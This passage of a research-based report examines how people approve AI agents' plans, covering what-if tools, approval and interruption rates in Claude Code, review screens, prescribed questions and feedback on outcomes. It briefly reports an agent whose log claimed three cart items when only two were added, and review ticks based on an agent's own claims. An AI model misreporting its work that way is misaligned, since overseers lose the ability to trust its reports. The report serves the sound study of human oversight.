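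The people who could not ask questions received no explanation of the conflicts, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than from being able to ask for it. To test this, the researchers could have given a third group the complete list of conflicts, which the software had calculated in advance. A list of 25 conflicts would be short enough to read, although 102 might be too many.

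Some participants wanted information that questions about conflicts would not have given them. When people without questions described the explanations they would have liked, 14% of the answers concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could return the way it had come.

### Typing questions or choosing them from a menu

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model makes such questions more useful. They gave 131 people 15 minutes to solve a harder version of the family-afternoon task, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. One group chose questions from a menu and received answers in fixed wording. The other group could type any question or click on a suggested one. A language model then translated the question for the planning software and put the answer into everyday language.

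| | Menu | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 65 | 66 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| People who reached the maximum | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with a true effect of the language model anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8, so a large benefit is unlikely. However, people with the language model gave it significantly higher ratings on both questions about how helpful the explanations were.

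The final scores do not establish that people performed better with the language model, although Fouilhé and colleagues describe their results as evidence of this. The higher ratings may still reflect a real advantage. People reached about the same score with only half as many questions, because the language model could query the planning software several times to answer one question.

In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33, but the menu group showed no such relationship. The language model's answers may have been more useful, but people also chose how many questions to ask. Keen participants may have asked the language model more, while those who were stuck may have clicked through more of the menu.

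Participants in a pilot study often struggled to formulate questions, so the researchers added suggested questions. About 62% of the questions in the language-model group came from these suggestions.

The researchers checked 100 questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most errors led it to ask for unnecessary clarification or skip a needed calculation. They did not measure how accurately it summarised the answers.

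No published study appears to have compared asking questions freely with reading a static summary among people who must approve a plan. Eifler and colleagues compared asking questions with receiving no explanation, and Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of asking. In both experiments, people chose the goals themselves. The nearest comparison is the experiment on court cases and professions, in which participants were no more accurate with interactive explanations than with static ones. But those participants judged single predictions, and they could not learn from the answers that a whole class of alternatives was impossible.

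### Asking an optimiser about a supply plan

Companies can also ask what-if questions about the plans their supply software produces. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023) describe OptiGuide, a system they developed at Microsoft and demonstrated on decisions about where to place servers. A user might ask in plain language how the cost would change with a different supplier. OptiGuide calculates the answer using optimisation software, which searches for the best plan under a mathematical model.

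*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives further examples. An operator might ask how much more a plan would cost if overall demand rose by 15%, or whether the company could still meet all demand if a factory closed. Because these questions change the circumstances as well as the plan, they are more useful to an approver than only asking why the plan includes a certain action. If a plan is cheap because it relies on one factory, asking what would happen if that factory closed may show how risky the plan is.

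How the software answers such a question can also affect the decision. Suppose a plan costs $10 million, and the optimiser calculates that a factory closure would raise the cost to $11 million. If it drew up a completely new plan to get that figure, $11 million is the cost for a company that knows about the closure in advance. A company that had already shipped materials to the factory might have to spend $13 million. An approver should therefore ask whether the original plan would stay in place if circumstances changed.

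The production-planning experiments suggest that even a correct answer does not guarantee a better decision. To find out whether a system such as OptiGuide improves approvals, a researcher would have to include flawed plans among those people review and compare how many of the flawed plans they reject with and without the system.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before running a command and can also present a plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests but reject 39% of the plans.

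People therefore do not approve everything automatically. They may examine plans more carefully than permission requests because the requests can come up dozens or hundreds of times a day, and because judging a command may require technical knowledge, whereas people know what they want the agent to build. But a user may reject a sound plan to add a requirement, and the rejection rate does not measure how many flawed plans people accept.

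The 97% approval rate could also be reasonable if nearly all commands are safe. To test how carefully people check them, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command during a programming session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding their approval would have improved safety very little. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make the automatic check the default on several plans from August 2026.

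Many users had already stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when it starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

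This is plausible, but the more experienced group may contain different people. Suppose 20 of 100 new users never check the agent's actions, and 60 of the other 80 stop using it. The share who never check then rises from 20% to 50%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Such a choice could show approvers an alternative they would not have thought to ask about. A Claude model classified these reasons, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations by hand.

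Data from outside Anthropic also suggests that people often skip a formal review. Amplifying, which tracks the use of coding agents, examined 268 changes that agents proposed and significant software projects accepted in July and August 2026. A human reviewer took part in 45.5% of them. The sample is small, and the rate varied widely by agent, from 44% for Claude Code to nearly 80% for GitHub Copilot.

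## What the cases predict for people who approve AI plans

Nobody appears to have compared people who have a what-if tool when they approve AI plans with people who don't, so a prediction has to rely on the most similar cases. In the table, "no clear change" means chance could explain the difference, and a dash means unknown or not applicable.

| Case | Who made the plan or decision first | Who chose the questions | Accuracy of the answers | Feedback | Time and confidence | Quality |
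|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) | User | User | Exact costs, but only three periods | Own costs | Longer; 87% thought the tool helped | No clear change |
| Cash management (Melone and colleagues, 1993) | User | User | – | Graphs of past results | No clear change in confidence | No clear change |
| Business game (*Decision Support System Effectiveness*) | User | User | – | Game results | Longer for three weeks; no clear change in confidence | Better |
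| Marketing game (van Bruggen and colleagues) | User | User | Off by 3% or 23% | Results each period | No clear change in confidence | Better |
| Forming a strategy (Dos Santos and Bariff) | User | Software guided some users | – | – | – | Better with guidance |
| Choosing goals (Eifler and colleagues) | Software, from the user's goals | User | Exact | Score of each plan | Same time limit; satisfaction mostly unchanged | Better in two of three settings |
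| Loans (He and colleagues) | AI | User | True to the AI, which was right 70% of the time | None | Longer; no clear change in confidence | No clear change |
| Everyday tasks (He and colleagues) | AI agent | Nobody; users could edit | – | Saw the plan carried out | Longer with full control; less confident | No clear change |

Decisions improved mostly when people made or shaped the plan themselves, and did not clearly improve in the two cases where people judged an AI's work. But the loan tool predicted only the AI's own recommendations, while the marketing tool forecast sales, so the table can't show whether the person's role or the kind of answer the tool gave mattered more.

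In production planning, accurate answers did not always lead to better decisions. Kottemann and Remus (1992) concluded from the planning research that what-if analysis does not predictably improve decisions, and that its effect depends partly on features of the model.

### What to expect from a what-if tool

Approvers with a what-if tool will very probably take longer. The production planners did, and so did people who judged loans and court cases. Some of the extra time in the loan study arose because people had to view at least two kinds of explanation in each conversation. Practice may reduce the delay, as it did in the business game.

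Approvers will probably value the tool too, though the evidence is less consistent. People who chose goals rated the answers about 6 out of 7 even in the setting where their plans did not significantly improve. However, confidence did not clearly rise in most of the cases in the table.

Moderate evidence supports the prediction that average approval quality may not improve. Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate about loans, defendants or birds, although all of those tasks involved a single answer, not a plan. In the agent study, editing plans did not improve participants' judgement of them, and He and colleagues found that it made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating. Refusal to take part was not the problem, since 104 of the 121 participants who could edit plans changed at least one.

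People could make more correct decisions overall and still approve more flawed plans. If 20 of every 100 plans were flawed and people accepted plans at the rates in the loan study, they would make 71 correct decisions with the GPT-4 assistant and 67 with advice only, but they would approve 19 flawed plans with the assistant and 14 with advice only.

Approvers who trust the tool too much will probably keep trusting it, because they rarely learn of their mistakes. Nobody carries out a rejected plan, so the approver never finds out whether it would have worked. This prediction relies more on reasoning about the job than on experiments. Most managers who had done worse with the production-planning tool still rated it helpful after seeing their costs, but clearer feedback changed people's minds about the decision rule.

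The weakest prediction is that approvers will neglect a simple check that works better. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* begins by noting that people have long resisted rules that could improve their decisions. The MBA students who neglected the rule all had the what-if tool, so the tool may not have caused the neglect. Organisations also sometimes adopt the better check. Anthropic made its automatic check the default after the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

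A more hopeful prediction is that questions should improve approvals when the answers are accurate, when they would reveal a flaw, and when the approver can act on it. People choosing goals had all three advantages, because the software listed the goals that conflicted and they could drop one immediately. The marketing game is evidence that accuracy matters. The agent's currency task is evidence that visibility matters, since far more people noticed the missing transaction once the agent had failed to make it. Support for this prediction is also moderate, because no experiment varied all three conditions.

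### How approving differs from planning

People can be very sure of work they did not do, though approvers should have some protection if overconfidence comes from being involved in making a plan. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect, which the supplied checks did not detect. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unrepaired, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

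An approver also sees the plan before deciding what a good plan would look like. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision before forming their own. Everyone in the loan study decided alone first, so that study may underestimate how readily an ordinary approver agrees.

An approver who can only accept or reject a plan benefits from a what-if question only if the answer changes that decision. The lamp seller can benefit from smaller findings, such as changing the price after learning that $25 earns slightly more than $24. The benefits seen in the marketing game may therefore not carry over to approvers, although those who can send a plan back with instructions are closer to planners. Restricting the choice may also reduce overconfidence, because the approver does not watch the plan improve with every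 trial.

Approvers have even less control when an agent does something irreversible before asking for approval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person is then only receiving a notification.

The answers may come from the same system that made the plan. This strengthens the pessimistic predictions, because an AI agent may describe its own mistakes as successes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Programmers in the coding study sometimes asked the agent to check its own code. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that this can look like verification without giving an independent judgement.

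Finally, the plan may be too complex or technical for the approver. In the coding study, beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. People who had used AI agents a lot did no better than others, so knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing the tool. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

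A what-if tool could help an approver who does not understand how a plan works. They can see that a delivery would arrive late even if they cannot follow the calculations behind the schedule, but they need some knowledge to think of what might delay it. The plan must also include enough detail. "Book a morning flight" looks right even if the agent later enters the wrong date.

### What twenty clean answers are worth

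An illustrative example shows how much a person can learn from what-if questions. Suppose an AI system draws up delivery plans, one in five of which is flawed. A flawed plan fails in 1% of the scenarios that the company might face, and a sound plan never fails. An approver picks 20 scenarios at random, and the tool answers every question accurately. If the plan is flawed, the chance that at least one answer exposes it is:

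1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If all 20 answers are clean, meaning that the plan succeeds in each scenario, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of a flaw:

(0.2 × 0.82) / (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8) = 17%

A flawed plan would produce twenty successes in a row 82% of the time, so those successes should lower the approver's estimated chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17%, even though they may feel like strong evidence. If the company orders an independent review whenever that chance is above 10%, it should still order one.

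Detecting 95% of flawed plans would take about 300 random questions. Few people would type that many, but software could run the scenarios automatically. If the model is accurate, running them all may be more useful than letting a person choose 20.

What-if questions expose a flawed plan in far fewer trials when they target the conditions under which it fails. Suppose that a flawed plan fails only when a supplier is late, which happens in 5% of scenarios, and that it fails in one out of five of those. Testing only late-supplier scenarios would reveal a failure in 20% of trials, compared with 1% if scenarios were chosen at random.

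| What the 20 questions are about | Chance of exposing a flawed plan | Chance of a flaw after 20 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 18% | 17% |
| Late suppliers | 99% | 0.3% |
| Five random scenarios, each in four nearly identical versions | 5% | 19% |
| Ordinary weeks, with every supplier on time | 0% | 20% |

Fourteen questions about late suppliers would be enough to detect 95% of flawed plans. Familiar questions detect fewer than random ones because they cover circumstances in which the plan is likely to work anyway. An approver who asks about 20 ordinary weeks may find the answers reassuring but learns nothing about the flaw.

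The model's accuracy also limits what questions can reveal. Suppose half of the flaws come from a wrong assumption in the model that also answers the questions, such as that suppliers are never late. No question to that model can expose those flaws. Even unlimited answers that revealed no problem would reduce the chance of a flaw only to 11%.

The coding study shows that people often don't ask the questions that would expose a mistake. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate a customer's balance, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

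In 6 of the 71 cases with silent defects, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code. They tested a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of the 35, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant. An approver therefore has to interpret the evidence correctly as well as test for the right risk.

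The delivery example also suggests why experience may not correct an approver's trust in the tool. If the approver accepts every plan, only one plan in 500 will be flawed and meet a scenario in which it fails. Someone who approves ten plans a week would see about one failure a year, and might conclude that the questions helped them catch nearly every flaw.

### Prescribed questions

If people ask the wrong questions, a company could prescribe better ones. The loan study suggests that making people look at more explanations isn't enough, since participants had to do so and still accepted most of the wrong advice. But guided use of a model improved decisions in Dos Santos and Bariff's experiment.

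*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prescribed questions about AI plans. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about something before they can continue. The 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted a flaw in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps).

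One group chose a step in each plan and identified an assumption the AI might have made. Another group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group did neither.

The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more demanding. Combining them with what-if questions may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants still thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so here too their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

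What-if tools may still be useful to approvers. The participants had to imagine the consequences of a change without software to calculate them, and a what-if question may be more useful when it has an accurate answer. The two kinds of question could also complement each other outside the experiment. In the delivery example, asking what the plan takes for granted could lead an approver to the late suppliers, and the approver could then use the what-if tool to test their effect.

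### Listing the assumptions for the approver

Software can also list a plan's assumptions, but people may benefit less from reading them than from working them out themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a review screen that showed a task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged four of the agent's answers with this screen and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

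| | Ordinary display | Review screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The review screen helped people catch errors faster, but not more of them. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people rejected two fewer right answers. People were also more confident when they missed an error. With the review screen, they were even slightly more confident then than when they caught one (4.2).

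The green ticks beside the requirements may have reassured them. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. But the study was very small, and the data are also compatible with almost no rise in confidence. The study also differed from the writing experiment in too many ways to show that finding assumptions is better than reading them.

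### Showing approvers what happened

Some evidence supports feedback on outcomes as a remedy. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants complete three coding tasks, showed them how their solutions had performed, and then had them complete three more.

| Tasks with a silent defect | Before seeing results | After seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 92% | 91% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
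| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Repaired it | 28% | 51% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.17 | 4.09 |

People checked about as often as before, but they recognised and repaired significantly more defects. Their confidence hardly changed. Feedback may therefore help people review better without helping them judge when they might be wrong.

Everyone saw the results, so the improvement could also have come from practice. After failing a task, one participant suspected that the remaining tasks contained a trap and checked them more carefully. An approver who does not expect traps might respond less.

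The effect of a visible failure may also wear off quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, participants repaired 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they repaired 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a long run of sound plans could undo the benefit of an occasional visible failure.

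In real approvals, people need feedback on more than the plans that went ahead. A company could run rejected plans in a simulation, or mix in some plans with known flaws and later tell approvers which flaws they missed. Including flawed plans would also show how many flaws approvers catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, time, workload and the quality of people's interventions, instead of only recording that an approval step exists.

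Predicted outcomes cannot replace actual ones. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions* recommends showing managers the likely results of their options so that they appreciate a good system. This makes sense for people who underrate an accurate model, but not for an approver whose model has the same errors as the plan.

### Recording confidence before and after

An approver could also record how sure they are before and after asking questions. In the delivery example, 20 clean answers to random questions justify going from 80% to 83% sure that the plan is sound. If an approver goes from 80% to 95%, asking the questions has probably raised their confidence too much. To make this comparison, a company would need a rough idea of how often plans are flawed.

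There is little evidence that recording confidence improves decisions. Ghosh and colleagues had every group rate how ready the AI's work was, both before and after the prescribed questions, so the experiment cannot show whether giving the ratings helped.

Confidence ratings may also be too similar to identify risky approvals. In the second half of the coding study, average confidence was 4.22 when people repaired a silent defect and 3.94 when they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they repaired.

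Finding a defect may have caused part of that difference, since people who found one had more work to do. Even so, it would take only a few seconds to ask approvers whether they checked a plan less thoroughly than usual, and a company could send the plan to a second reviewer if they say yes.
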